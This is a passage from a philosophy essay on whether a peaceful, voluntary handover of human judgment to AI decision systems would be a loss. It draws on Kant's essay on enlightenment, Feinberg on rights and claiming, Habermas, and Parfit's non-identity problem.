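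A duty to respect judgment would condemn some ways of giving it up and not others. A man who burns down a law library because he finds argument tedious shows the blindness Raz has in mind. A surgeon who follows the system's advice to save her patient does not, because she may value judgment highly and still value the patient more. A duty to preserve judgment would also be much harder to fulfil than the duty to preserve a painting. The painting's owner can mostly leave it alone, but judging lasts only as long as people do it, so a duty to keep it going would take up part of their lives. Raz's example does not show that respect for a value can demand that much. He expects his examples to convince only people who at least half wish to be persuaded.

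### Keeping what already exists

Since the AI systems decide at least as well as people do, someone who cares only about how much value the world contains has no obvious reason to resist replacing human judgment with theirs. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. On this view, a village has a reason to keep its medieval church even if it could exchange it for a slightly finer new one.

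In his paper, Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond the amount or type of value in it. We can value it as the particular thing it is, as someone might value one old oak and not just any oak that stood in its place. We can also value it because of its relation to us, as someone might keep a cheap watch because it was their grandfather's. He adds more briefly that we must accept some things as given and not shape everything to our own purposes.

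People could value human judging for the particular practice it is, including its hung juries and families who stay up all night over a hard decision. They could also value it because it is theirs. But a reason that depends on their own relation to the practice applies only to them, not to an impartial observer or a successor who had never judged anything, so it gives little support to the impersonal view.

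Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of why we should not simply replace valuable things. The first appeals to the thing's existence, the second to the attitudes we should have towards it, and the third to how an outcome affects the thing itself. Nebel favours the third. It applies well to a church, which demolition plainly affects for the worse. It is harder to apply to a practice, because a practice does not exist apart from the people who take part in it, and they may be happy to stop.

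*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers a way to account for many of Cohen's cases without any bias. It argues that someone who wants to maximise value can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value, so that the medieval church is worth more than the finer new one. Human judging has a long history, which would count in its favour. This advantage would shrink, though, because by the third generation the AI systems would have a history of their own that included every important decision for decades.

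A sceptic might put the bias down to attachment. We would not want to change the mind of a woman who refuses to exchange her husband for a slightly kinder man, but her refusal may show only that love distorts our preferences in fortunate ways. Even if the bias is justified, it must have limits. A reason strong enough to justify keeping an old church instead of replacing it with a slightly finer one may be far too weak to justify keeping human surgeons in charge when a machine would lose fewer patients.

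The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that valuing a thing normally involves seeing reasons to sustain it, and that people use traditions to carry what they value beyond a single life. The University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015) summarises a lecture in which he argues that this disposition to conserve what we value strongly supports concern for the survival and flourishing of later generations. On this account, a first-generation judge who loves her work has good reason to want people to go on judging after her death, even if she owes this to no one in particular.

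Scheffler also considers whether the disposition involves an irrational bias about time. People have been judging for many thousands of years, and no handover can undo that. If only the total amount of judging mattered, another century would add little. Most people who regret the end of judging care about its continuing, and they need to explain why it would be worse for judging to end a century early than to have started a century late. Scheffler's account also provides less support as the handover proceeds, because if the reasons to sustain judging depend on people valuing it, those reasons weaken as people stop caring. The third generation may have none. The only value left would be one that does not depend on anyone caring about it.

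### The parallel with human extinction

The debate about why human extinction would be bad raises nearly the same problem. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, so their deaths do not seem to be all that would make extinction so terrible. A common explanation is that a vast number of flourishing lives would never begin. That explanation gives no reason to regret the peaceful handover, after which people continue to live and flourish. But Mogensen also describes a view, held by Cohen and Johann Frick, that humanity itself is an existing thing of value that we ought to conserve.

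According to Fanciullo's summary, Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures are, and that responding properly to this value requires a disposition to ensure that humanity survives. Frick need not think that a larger population is better, just as somebody can want tigers to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible. An advocate of the impersonal view could argue similarly that anyone who appreciates the value of human judgment will want it to survive, whether or not its survival benefits people.

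*‘Humanity’*, a paper on the concept, reports no clear agreement among philosophers in this debate about what the word means. If humanity is a biological species, the handover leaves it healthy. But if Frick's argument is about beings who can ask what they ought to do and work out an answer, the handover destroys what he wants to save, even though it kills no one.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns instead asks what complaints people could make about extinction. She uses Scanlon's theory, which excludes impersonal grounds, so on her view the loss of civilisation or intelligent life does not by itself make causing extinction wrong. People who never come to exist have no complaint either. The remaining complaints come from people who suffer pain, early death or despair because humanity is ending. In the peaceful handover, nobody suffers pain or early death, and those who despair are mostly holdouts.

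Frick and Finneron-Burns can both be right, because Finneron-Burns asks what would wrong people and Frick asks what we have reason to prevent. Likewise, a holdout could accept that her neighbours did not wrong her by giving up judgment and still think they had a good reason to keep it. Frick's argument would support her view only if judgment has the kind of value he finds in humanity. His comparison with art and cultures makes that plausible but does not prove it.

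In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts views about extinction into three kinds. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. Further-loss views count an additional loss beyond that process, and pro-extinctionist views hold that extinction would be better than survival. The impersonal view of human judgment is a further-loss view. Someone who took an equivalence view of human judgment would find nothing bad in the peaceful handover as we have stipulated it.

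Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the human species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, leaving our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict. The last people who can judge might face a similar conflict. They would have partial reasons to continue, because they love the practice and have put work into it, but impartial reasons to stop, because better decisions would save patients.

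### A language, the duel and a craft

Some practices have already died out, and our reactions to their loss provide a little evidence about what kind of loss the end of human judgment would be. Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker of Ubykh, a language from the Caucasus with more than eighty consonants, died in Turkey in 1992. Linguists had recorded him at length, and the people around him could speak Turkish. It is hard to say who was worse off for the loss of the language, yet many people who hear the story think the world lost something.

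Part of this regret concerns the Ubykh people, whom the Russian conquest drove from their homeland in the 1860s. But some of it would probably remain if they had all moved to Turkey by choice and gladly given up their language. That imagined case resembles the peaceful handover, so the remaining regret is some evidence for the impersonal view. The end of judgment might be a greater loss than the end of Ubykh, because the grandchildren of Ubykh speakers have another language that serves most of the same purposes, while the successors have no other human practice to replace judging.

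A practice can, however, be old, skilled and shared and still not be worth preserving. Duelling had a long history and exacting rules, it took courage, and nobody could do it alone. It was also a bad way to settle quarrels, and it killed people. It died out in Britain in the middle of the nineteenth century, and hardly anyone thinks the world is poorer for it.

A member of the third generation might think much the same about human judging after reading how much an asylum decision once depended on which judge the applicant drew. One difference is that danger was part of the purpose of a duel, whereas mistakes are only a by-product of judging. That difference matters less once a better way of deciding exists, because people who insist on judging then know that some patients will die as a result.

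Power looms took away most of hand weaving's economic importance, but people still weave by hand because they enjoy it, and it would be odd to say that the craft had vanished. If judgment could survive like this, a few thousand people might preserve most of its impersonal value while everyone else gave it up. Asking that a few thousand people keep judging is a much smaller demand than the holdout's claim that her neighbours should judge with her.

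Judgment would lose more by becoming a hobby than weaving did. An amateur weaver still makes a real scarf, but a club that debates invented murder trials makes no real decisions. To preserve judgment in full, people would have to make some real decisions, perhaps about their own affairs, such as how to run a school or whether to move a village back from an eroding cliff.

### Whether a loss must be bad for someone

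The impersonal view fails if nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. The philosopher Larry Temkin calls a version of this principle "the Slogan", which holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if there is no one for whom it is worse in any respect. The principle is attractive because morality seems to be about how individuals fare. Believing in a bad thing that affects nobody can seem superstitious, and anyone who asks people to make sacrifices to prevent it should be able to say whom the sacrifices would help.

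Temkin's best-known counterexample concerns saints and sinners. Suppose that in the afterlife the worst sinners come to fare better than the saints, while the saints lose nothing. This is better for the sinners and worse for no one, yet it seems worse in one respect, because the wicked fare better than the good. If Temkin is right, the principle is false. But the example is about justice, which still concerns how people fare compared with what they deserve, so someone could accept an exception for justice and still deny that human judgment has value beyond its value for people. Temkin also takes the idea behind the principle seriously, and has developed a limited person-affecting view of his own.

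Someone could accept the principle and still object to the handover. A weaker version requires only that a bad thing be bad for some present or future person. If Mill was right that using one's own judgment is part of well-being, lacking it might be bad for the successors, although it is hard to say they are worse off when most of them would not otherwise have existed. The dispute would then be about how good a life without judgment can be.

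The charge of nostalgia would apply even if the principle were false. People who write about the value of judgment usually have good judgment themselves, and grew up among others who admired it. Plato has Socrates tell a story in which writing threatens to ruin people's memories, but few of us would now give up books to have better memories.

One way to check for nostalgia is to reverse the case and consider a people who have always followed excellent advice and have never judged anything. Someone offers them the ability to judge, but warns that if they use it they will decide some things worse than their advisers would, and several thousand more of them will die each year as a result. It isn't obvious that they should accept. If they should refuse the ability but we should keep it, the difference is presumably that we already have it. Cohen would count that as a reason to keep it, though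 his critics would call it nostalgia.

Mill thought that we should compare two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. Delegators have lived both with and without judging, but their choice to stop is weak evidence against its value in itself, because they stopped for the sake of better decisions, and most of them chose before they had experienced being unable to judge. Holdouts have only lived with judgment and successors only without it, so nobody's preference is a very good guide. The origin of an attachment to judging does not show that the attachment is mistaken, and a successor's indifference has an equally unflattering explanation, since she has never known anything else.

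### Whether AI systems could carry judging on

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view, which gives no being extra weight for being human. If AI systems have interests and can live well, their welfare counts too, and a civilisation in which they make the decisions might contain far more good than one that humans run. Preferring human control would then be a form of partiality, like favouring one's own country.

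Much of this case depends on whether AI systems have interests, which is unsettled. If they don't, an impartial observer would still count the benefits that people get from better decisions. Either way, the conclusion is about the overall balance, so someone could agree that the handover was good on balance and still regard the end of human judging as a loss, just as the village under the reservoir was a loss even though people gained clean water.

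Whether there is such a loss depends partly on whether the systems judge or, in Smith's sense, only reckon. If they judge, someone who values judgment wherever it occurs may think nothing of value has ended, particularly if the systems give reasons to one another and answer for their decisions.

Practices can pass to new participants. English survived its spread to hundreds of millions of people with no English ancestors. They learned it from people who already spoke it, and old and new speakers could correct each other. AI systems learn from human writing, including court judgments and medical case reports, so if they judge at all, the early ones might count as apprentices. By the third generation, no human could correct the systems or assess their reasons. It is unclear whether they would still be carrying on the same practice or doing something merely descended from it.

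We can express the size of the loss in terms of these uncertainties. Let V be the final value of judging as people now do it, p the probability that the AI systems judge, and h the share of V that depends on human beings doing the judging. If the systems only reckon, the handover loses all of V, and if they judge, it loses hV. The expected loss is

(1 − p)V + phV.

If p is one half and h is one fifth, the loss is 0.5V + 0.1V = 0.6V. Nobody can give these numbers with confidence. Someone who values human judging as a particular practice would choose a high h, and would regret the handover almost as much whether or not the machines judge. With a low h, the loss depends heavily on whether they do, which is a strong reason to find out while people can still assess the answer.

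### Human agency or less evil

Even if human judgment has great value, keeping it might mean that other people suffer from bad decisions. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, asks whether human moral agency is worth keeping if giving it up would reduce evil in the world. Berber compares this with the theological problem of why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow evil. One answer, associated with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, is that a world with free will is worth the evil that people use it to do. A world in which machines make the important decisions would resemble the one God rejected on this account, because it would contain less evil but people would not act as moral agents.

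Anyone who accepts Plantinga's answer has some reason to resist the handover. People who think free will could not justify the murder of a child will probably also doubt that human judgment could justify avoidable deaths in hospital. The comparison is imperfect because people who have stopped acting as moral agents can start again, but Berber argues that stopping permanently has the same consequences as never having the ability, and the third generation has stopped permanently.

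People have given up some agency before. As Berber notes, the law requires them to let courts settle their disputes, and most people regard that as a mark of civilisation. So they do not generally think that agency must be kept in every case. But in court another human being still uses judgment to make the decision, so the legal system is not a precedent for ending human judgment altogether.

One compromise is for AI systems to advise and humans to make the final decision. Berber finds this attractive in theory but sees practical difficulties. Waiting for a person to check a diagnosis could use up the time the system was supposed to save. A doctor who overrules a system that makes fewer mistakes than she does may also get more blame if she is wrong, so she may accept its advice even when she disagrees. The philosopher John Danaher describes the agency left in such cases as something like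 rubber-stamping.

Berber leaves open whether any benefit could outweigh the loss of human agency as a whole, and suggests considering each area of decision-making separately. People might accept automation where it would save hundreds of lives and refuse it where it would only increase profits. This fits the impersonal view fairly well, because human judgment could survive in some areas even if it disappeared from surgery.

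Separate decisions could still add up to the loss of the whole practice. Suppose there are twenty areas, and human judging survives as long as people keep at least one. Handing over any of the first nineteen then preserves the full value of that survival, so a committee that considers only its own area will hand it over for even a small improvement. The committee for the last area would decide whether human judging survives at all, perhaps without knowing it, and perhaps in an area where human mistakes kill people.

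A society that valued judgment for its own sake would therefore choose in advance which areas to reserve for humans, much as heritage law protects selected buildings, and it would choose areas where mistakes do little damage. Keeping humans in charge of surgery could cause many deaths. If a town decided for itself where to build its next bridge, the only harm might be a badly placed bridge, and even a modest final value in human judgment could outweigh that.

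## Whether people can give up the standing to make claims

A society that reserves bridge-building for human judgment treats judgment as one good among many, to be traded against safety and convenience. Someone who claims a right to human judgment treats it as one more thing a person might have a right to, like a vote or an education. But people also need judgment to weigh goods against each other, and to decide whether anyone has wronged them. On a third view of the handover, this is what makes the loss so serious. We can set the view out as an argument:

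1. To make a claim against someone, a person has to judge what he owes her and decide whether to insist on it.
2. Someone who can never make a claim lacks the full standing of a holder of rights.
3. By the third generation, nobody can judge.
4. So the handover takes away the standing on which all of people's rights depend.
5. Nobody may give up this standing for good, either for herself or for those who come after her.

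The first two premises owe most to the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, and the last to Immanuel Kant.

### The book, the pastor and the doctor

Kant's *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) defines enlightenment as a person's emergence from minority, the inability to use her own understanding without someone else's direction. Her minority is self-incurred if she has the understanding but lacks the courage to use it. Kant writes that minority is comfortable, because a person with a book that understands for her, a pastor who has a conscience for her and a doctor who chooses her diet need not think as long as she can pay. Someone who delegates her judgment is in much the same position, except that she has one adviser instead of three.

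Kant also blames the advisers, who keep people in a kind of baby walker and then warn them that walking alone is dangerous, although they would soon learn after a few falls. In the peaceful handover nobody frightens anyone, but the danger is greater than Kant supposed, because the mistakes people make while learning to use their own judgment can harm others, as when a surgeon who is still learning injures a patient.

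*Authority, Publicity, and the Spirit of Freedom*, a study of Kant's essay, argues that his complaint holds even if the advice is good. The journal that published the essay was the public outlet of a secret society in Berlin. Its members, who included civil servants, clergymen and physicians, mostly thought of enlightenment as replacing error with truth. But Kant was concerned with authority, and a reader who swaps a book full of errors for a book full of truths still relies on a book instead of thinking for himself. On this reading, we cannot answer Kant by stipulating that the AI systems decide at least as well as people do.

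Schulting explains in *Maturity, Freedom of Thought and Emancipation* that, for Kant, a person may learn from an expert such as a doctor as long as she remains responsible for what she accepts. If she treats the doctor's authority as absolute, she passes that responsibility on to him and incapacitates herself. Schulting traces the duty to think for oneself to freedom, the only innate right that Kant recognised. This would be a duty to oneself, with the difficulties that such duties raise.

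Kant's word for minority, *Unmündigkeit*, was also the legal term for the status of people who could not represent themselves in court and needed a guardian to speak for them. It applied to children and, in his day, to women of any age. A minor in this sense is very nearly someone who cannot make a claim.

### The synod and its successors

Kant then asks whether a synod of clergymen could bind itself by oath to an unalterable creed, and so keep its members and the people under guardianship for ever. He answers that such a contract would be "absolutely null and void", even if the highest powers in the state ratified it. He argues that one age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge or correcting its errors, because that would be a crime against human nature. Later generations could rightly reject the agreement. His test for any law is whether a people could impose it on itself.

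The handover differs from the synod's oath in two important ways. Kant's remedy for the oath is that later generations may ignore what their ancestors decided, but that doesn't help successors who cannot decide for themselves. The synod's creed would also stop knowledge from growing, whereas after the handover medicine advances and the systems correct old mistakes. If Kant objected to the oath only because it preserves errors, he would have little objection to the handover. His objection applies to the handover only if people must do the correcting themselves, and we should expect him to think they must if his concern was authority.

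Kant thought that a public would almost inevitably enlighten itself if its rulers left it free, because a few people would always think for themselves and encourage others to do the same. He did not foresee a case like the handover, in which a free public gives up its own judgment and eventually no one is left who thinks for themselves.

### Whose right it is

Kant says that a person may postpone enlightenment for himself for a while, but that renouncing it, for himself or even more for posterity, violates "the sacred right of humanity". It is unclear who holds this right. Another English translation has "man's divine rights", which suggests that each man holds them. The German original, *Beantwortung der Frage*, has the plural *die heiligen Rechte der Menschheit*. Like the English "humanity", *Menschheit* can mean all human beings together or the quality that makes each of them human.

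If the right belongs to each person, then every successor has a complaint against the people who renounced enlightenment on her behalf, and the handover violates rights in the ordinary way. But this reading does not easily explain why Kant denies that a delegator can renounce enlightenment only for herself, since people can usually waive their own rights.

He may instead have meant the humanity *in* each person, her capacity to reason and set her own ends, which he thought everyone must respect in herself and in others. This would explain why a delegator's consent makes no difference, since the capacity is not hers to give up. This reading also fits the sentence best, because it covers what she does to both herself and posterity. But a right that its holder can't waive, and that a successor could not even claim, is hard to tell apart from a duty owed to nobody.

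There is some evidence that Kant meant the species. In the sentence just before, *Menschheit* progresses from one period to the next, which no single person does. But he uses a different word, *Menschengeschlecht*, when he mentions keeping enlightenment from the human race. A right of the species would at least survive even if every living person consented to give it up. However, Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argues that a species cannot have rights because it has no wants or beliefs of its own, even though an individual elephant has interests. A state or a church can have rights because it has officers who act for it under its rules, but humankind as a whole has no such officers. If Feinberg is right, a crime against the species has no victim, and Kant, if he meant the species, holds a severe version of the impersonal view.

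### A handover that people could reverse

Kant objects to permanence. He allows that a people might accept a fixed religious order for a short, definite time while it waits for a better one. Everyone, including the clergy, must stay free to publish criticisms of the order, and it must be open to change once enough people see its faults. But a people may never agree, even for one lifetime, to an order that nobody may question in public.

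A country that put AI systems in charge of its hospitals for ten years at a time, and kept debating whether to renew the arrangement, would seem to meet these conditions. But suppose it also closes the schools that teach judgment. The youngest people who learned to judge are twenty-five when the first term begins, seventy-five at the fifth renewal, and ninety-five at the seventh. By then hardly any voters can assess the systems' record, so people ask the systems whether to renew. The arrangement is still temporary in law, but at some point it became permanent in practice without anyone having voted for that.

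So a handover is reversible in Kant's sense only if living people could reverse it and the public could follow their reasons. The holdout asks for much more. People could delegate surgery, sentencing and treaties if they kept the ability to judge whether the delegation was going well, and taught it to their children. They may not be able to maintain that ability with so little else to practise on. If they can, Kant gives no reason to condemn the rest of the handover, though he might still think the delegators lazy.

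### A kind world without claims

Kant gives a reason not to renounce the standing to make claims. Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, imagines a place called Nowheresville to find out what that standing is worth. Its people are as kind as we care to imagine, but they have no rights. They can have duties, but they don't owe them to one another. Drivers must stop at red lights because the law requires it, but if two cars collide, neither driver has a grievance against the other. A servant who does splendid work deserves a reward, but he is grateful if his master gives him one and doesn't think of complaining if his master forgets.

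Feinberg even allows promises and marriages in Nowheresville, but people there owe it to God or a sovereign to keep them. An unfaithful husband wrongs God, not his wife. Feinberg compares him to a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will happily apologize to his father, but he bitterly resents having to apologize to his brother, because that would mean admitting that he can wrong his brother.

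People in Nowheresville do not make claims. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, only Jones, or someone acting for him, can claim the money or forgive the debt. Feinberg thinks this ability lets people look each other in the eye as equals, and he suggests that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims". If so, the successors have lost some of their dignity, however well the systems look after them.

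If the people of Nowheresville have no rights, nobody can wrong them. Feinberg thinks their world is worse than ours, but he does not say that its existence wrongs them. He also writes, however, that they have no *notion* of rights, which is different from having no rights. On his account, a person can have a claim without knowing it, and a moral right is a claim that others should recognise under moral principles. A servant whose master withholds the wages they agreed on might therefore have a right to the money, even if the idea has never occurred to either of them. In that case, people in Nowheresville wrong each other all the time without noticing. Even then, what wrongs the servant is his master's keeping the wages. The lack of a practice of claiming is a further misfortune, and it wrongs the servant only if somebody had a duty to give him that practice or not to take it away.

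The successors are better off than this in one respect. They have contracts and courts, and they can make many claims without judgment in the sense used here, because a rule settles the matter. If a successor's adviser tells her that a shop owes her forty euros, she can take the receipt back and ask for the money. But she can't decide whether a friend's broken promise is worth a quarrel, whether his excuse is any good, or whether to let it go because he has had a bad year. So the first premise of the argument is too strong. It holds only for claims that no rule settles, which include most claims between friends and relatives and the hardest ones in court.

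### Habermas on the self-understanding of the species

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas reached a related view by considering genetic engineering. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, he discusses parents who choose an embryo's genes to give their child, say, a talent for mathematics. He does not think an embryo is a person with rights, so he cannot object that the parents violate its rights.

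Habermas therefore distinguishes human dignity from the dignity of human life. People have human dignity as members of a community who can make demands on one another and must answer those demands. Human life deserves a different kind of respect, even before birth and after death. He mentions a law in the German state of Bremen under which fetuses would be buried anonymously in collective graves. Few people think fetuses should have the same funerals as everyone else, but most would be appalled to see them treated as rubbish.

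Habermas also separates moral questions from ethical ones. Moral questions are about what is equally good for everyone, and he expects them to have answers that everyone could accept. Ethical questions are about who we are and how we want to live, and different people and nations may answer them differently. But one ethical question concerns all human beings: whether we can see ourselves as authors of our own lives and as one another's equals. He calls our answer the ethical self-understanding of the species. He thinks morality depends on this self-understanding and would begin to weaken if we lost it.

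On this account, parents who design a child put at risk her sense of being someone who can hold rights on equal terms with others, though they deprive her of no particular right. Habermas is especially troubled that she cannot undo what they did: "No dependence on another person must be irreversible." An adolescent can argue with her upbringing and reject some of it, because her parents brought her up partly by giving reasons, but she cannot do the same with a genetic choice they made for her.

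The successors are an awkward case for him. Upbringing made them what they are, and he regards upbringing as open to challenge, but theirs didn't give them the ability to challenge it, so for them it is about as final as a genetic trait. But unlike the engineered child, who has to live with her parents' plans for her, they were not designed by anyone. Their condition is a by-product of other people's convenience. They are also still one another's equals, since they all depend on the systems to the same degree.

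Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy, among others, objected that a person's standing should not depend on whether her genes came from chance or from somebody's choice. Habermas replied that the harm is to how she understands herself, and does not depend on other people treating her badly. This reply does little to support the case against the handover, because the successors are content and their self-regard is no lower than anyone else's. An opponent of the handover has to say that the successors have lost a status, whether or not they feel the loss.

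Habermas says that whether to go on being moral at all is an ethical question, not a moral one, and he does not conclude that anyone has a right to morality's survival. He thinks a life without moral feeling would not be worth living, but he offers this as a judgment about what kind of beings we want to be. *Ruptured formalism*, a critique of the book, points out that he had previously avoided judging the content of people's ethical outlooks, but stops avoiding it once the whole species is involved. Delegators could make the same complaint and ask why the self-image of people who like judging should bind people who don't. Habermas could answer that this self-image is what allows people with different outlooks to treat each other fairly. But that answer assumes that we must protect whatever morality and rights presuppose, and he would need to defend this assumption separately.

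### Rights that other people claim

Infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities are a problem for the second premise, that someone who can't make claims lacks the full standing of a right-holder. They have rights, and other people claim those rights for them. In his 1974 essay, Feinberg uses such cases to argue that a being can have rights without understanding them or being able to go to court, as long as it has interests that someone else can represent. A rock has no interests, and Feinberg thinks a patient who has permanently lost all awareness has none either. The successors have many interests. They fall ill, fall in love and mind being cheated, so on this account they have rights even if none of them could ever work out a hard case.

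Hart's will theory would give a different answer, but most people take that as a reason to doubt the theory. Feinberg's earlier remark about dignity faces a similar problem. If dignity were the capacity to assert claims, a woman whose disability prevented her from ever asserting one would have no dignity. A theory that implies this is harder to believe than the claim that the successors keep their dignity.

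A defender of the third view can make a weaker claim. Infants have rights without claiming anything, but they live among adults who do make claims, and the practice might not survive if nobody took part in it. This seems right, but it changes the conclusion. The successors would keep their rights, but the practice of claiming things from one another would disappear. That practice is a participatory good, perhaps the most important one, and we have already seen how hard it is to show that anybody has a right to such a good.

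### Whether rights protect what they depend on

People do not automatically have a right to whatever their rights depend on, so the practice of claiming may not be special just because every other right depends on it. Nobody can have rights without existing, yet Feinberg finds no reason to think that anyone has a right to come into existence. He imagines that all human beings convert to an ascetic religion and voluntarily stop having children. He writes that the end of the species would be "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy", but that it would violate no one's rights. If people may end every right by leaving nobody to hold one, it is not obvious why they may not end the practice of claiming. The handover differs because it leaves successors who might complain, but their complaint would be about what happened to them, and would not follow just from the fact that rights have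 preconditions.

Another argument for the precondition is that people contradict themselves if they reject it, but the contradiction is weak, if it is one at all. A delegator who insists that she has a right to stop judging is making a claim, and so relies on the practice she wants to abandon. But people can use a practice to end it, as when a club's members vote at a properly conducted meeting to dissolve the club.

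The legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whose essay on individual rights and collective goods Nino reprinted in *Rights* (1992), gives a more careful argument of this type. He starts from the rule that anyone who argues with another person has to take her seriously. I break this rule if I tell you that a cleverer person would see through my argument but that you will have to accept it. Alexy admits that the rule does not oblige me to respect you when we are not arguing, so he adds a second step. People who can take part as equals in justifying the rules they live by would be acting against their own abilities and interests if they agreed to a social order that did not take them seriously as individuals. No such order could win agreement in a fair discussion, so any acceptable order must include some individual rights.

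We could extend the second step to the handover, since people who agreed to let their judgment die out would be acting against their own abilities. But they would less clearly be acting against their interests, because they would get better decisions in return. Alexy concludes only that an acceptable order contains some individual rights, and the successors' order does contain some. Like Raz, he allows that a state can have a duty to provide a collective good to which no individual has a right, and the survival of judgment might be such a good.

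### Claims without a claimant

The systems could also make claims on the successors' behalf. Feinberg describes two kinds of representative. One only passes on instructions, like a telephone. The other is an expert, such as a trustee or a lawyer, who decides what is best for the person he represents and may need nothing from that person. A system of the second kind could detect that a landlord had overcharged a successor, demand the money back, weigh the landlord's excuses, and settle for half. Her interests might be better protected than people's were when they had to stand up for themselves.

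The person an expert represents can usually hire him, give him new instructions and dismiss him. Feinberg argues that representation is possible without any of this, since small children have trustees they never chose. But other adults appoint those trustees and can remove them, and no human being could competently appoint or remove the successors' representatives. We have stipulated that something else keeps the systems answerable to human interests, so the successors need not fear that their representatives will cheat them, but they are still minors in Kant's sense.

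A claimant also seems to do some things that no one else can do for her. Suppose a man forgets that he promised to drive his sister to their father's funeral, and she misses it. Her system can establish that he was at fault, obtain an apology and advise her that the matter is closed. She may stop being angry, but it is doubtful that she has forgiven him if she has never weighed what he did against his excuse and decided to let it go. The same goes for releasing him from a promise, or refusing to.

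Feinberg says that the legal rights of an unborn child are mostly placeholders for rights she will take over later. Similarly, a trustee who manages a small girl's money acts for someone who will one day be able to question his accounts, whereas the successors' systems act for people who will never be able to question them. The delegators could give up making claims of their own, one at a time or all at once, without wronging anyone merely by doing so. But they could not consent for their grandchildren, so whether the grandchildren have been wronged depends on what the people who raised them owed them.

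## Later people who exist only because of the handover

A successor born ninety years after the handover began might exist only because her grandmother had a free evening. Her grandmother had trained as a magistrate but no longer had case papers to read, so she went to a sailing club, where she met the man she married. The successor might complain that earlier generations let judgment die out and left her unable to judge. They could answer that if they had kept it alive, her grandparents would never have met and she would never have existed. Because she has a good life, it is hard to say what they should have done differently for her sake.

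Later people who exist only because of the handover raise the non-identity problem. Parfit (1984) begins *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, with the claim that if a person's parents had not conceived her within a month of when they did, she would never have existed, because a different egg and sperm would have produced somebody else. Any large social change affects who meets whom and when couples conceive, so the share of people who owe their existence to it grows over time. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thinks that after one or two centuries, everyone in a community would owe their existence to the policy it had chosen. The handover takes only three generations, so some successors might have existed anyway. But it changes how almost everyone spends the day, and without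 it most of the third generation would probably never have been born.

In Parfit's main example, a community can either deplete certain resources or conserve them. If it depletes them, people live slightly better for two centuries, but for many centuries after that the quality of life is much lower than it would have been under conservation. The people of those later centuries have lives worth living, and under conservation they would never have existed. Depletion is therefore not worse for them, and it even benefits them if causing someone to exist can be a benefit, which philosophers dispute. Parfit nevertheless believes that such a large fall in the quality of life gives the community a moral reason to conserve, and the problem is to explain that reason.

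Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, describes the problem as five plausible premises that yield an implausible conclusion. The part that concerns the successors goes roughly like this:

1. The handover does not make a successor worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
3. An act wrongs someone only if it harms her.
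4. So the handover does not wrong any successor.

Boonin's full version also assumes that the act harms nobody else and that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. We can leave those premises aside for now, since the holdouts have their own complaint and the question here is whether anyone wronged the successor herself.

Someone might object that this same successor could have been born into a world that had kept judgment. Her grandparents could have met at the club and conceived at the same moments even if magistrates had still been busy, though this would have been wildly improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a response of this kind, which holds that the usual argument miscalculates the probabilities. When the handover began, her birth was wildly improbable whatever anyone did, so nobody chose the handover in order to give her life,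 and she owes the delegators no thanks for it. But without the handover, she would still almost certainly never have existed.

### Whether a missing ability is a harm

The second premise relies on the comparative account of harm. Gardner (2014), in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, discusses a non-comparative account, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes her to be in a bad state. A delegator who loses her judgment may suffer comparative harm, because she could once judge and still could if she had kept practising. A third-generation successor never had that ability and would not have existed without the handover, so she has no earlier condition or alternative life to compare with her present one. If the handover harmed her, the harm must apparently be non-comparative. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, similarly argues that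 the act that creates a child with a harmful condition can be bad for him without being worse for him.

In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, a gold bar falls from the sky and hits you on the head. You may keep the gold, which more than makes up for the injury, but the bar still harmed you. Shiffrin thinks that we may harm someone without her consent to spare her a greater harm, as a surgeon does with an unconscious patient, but not merely to give her a benefit. Creating someone doesn't spare her a greater harm, because people who never exist don't suffer from it. If Shiffrin is right, then the benefits of life can't by themselves justify the harms that come with it.

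MIT OpenCourseWare's notes *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* use the example of Jimmy, who has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. Jimmy's pain makes it easy to call his state bad, but it is much less clear that the successors are in a bad state, because they are healthy and content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several standards that we could apply to these later people. Elizabeth Harman lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. Only disability might apply to someone born after the handover, but she can do everything that the people around her can do. Another proposal sets the threshold at a normal quality of life, which she easily reaches unless "normal" refers to the abilities of people long dead. Bonnie Steinbock requires a decent minimum, meaning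 a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. If we added judgment to that list, a happy child whose intellectual disability will always prevent her from judging would fall below the minimum, and few people would want to say that.

Shiffrin's own idea of harm may suit the successors better. She thinks harms make a person endure part of her life instead of choosing or endorsing it. A successor chooses few of the important things in her life. She would probably endorse most of them if asked, but her endorsement counts for less than usual because she cannot weigh the alternatives.

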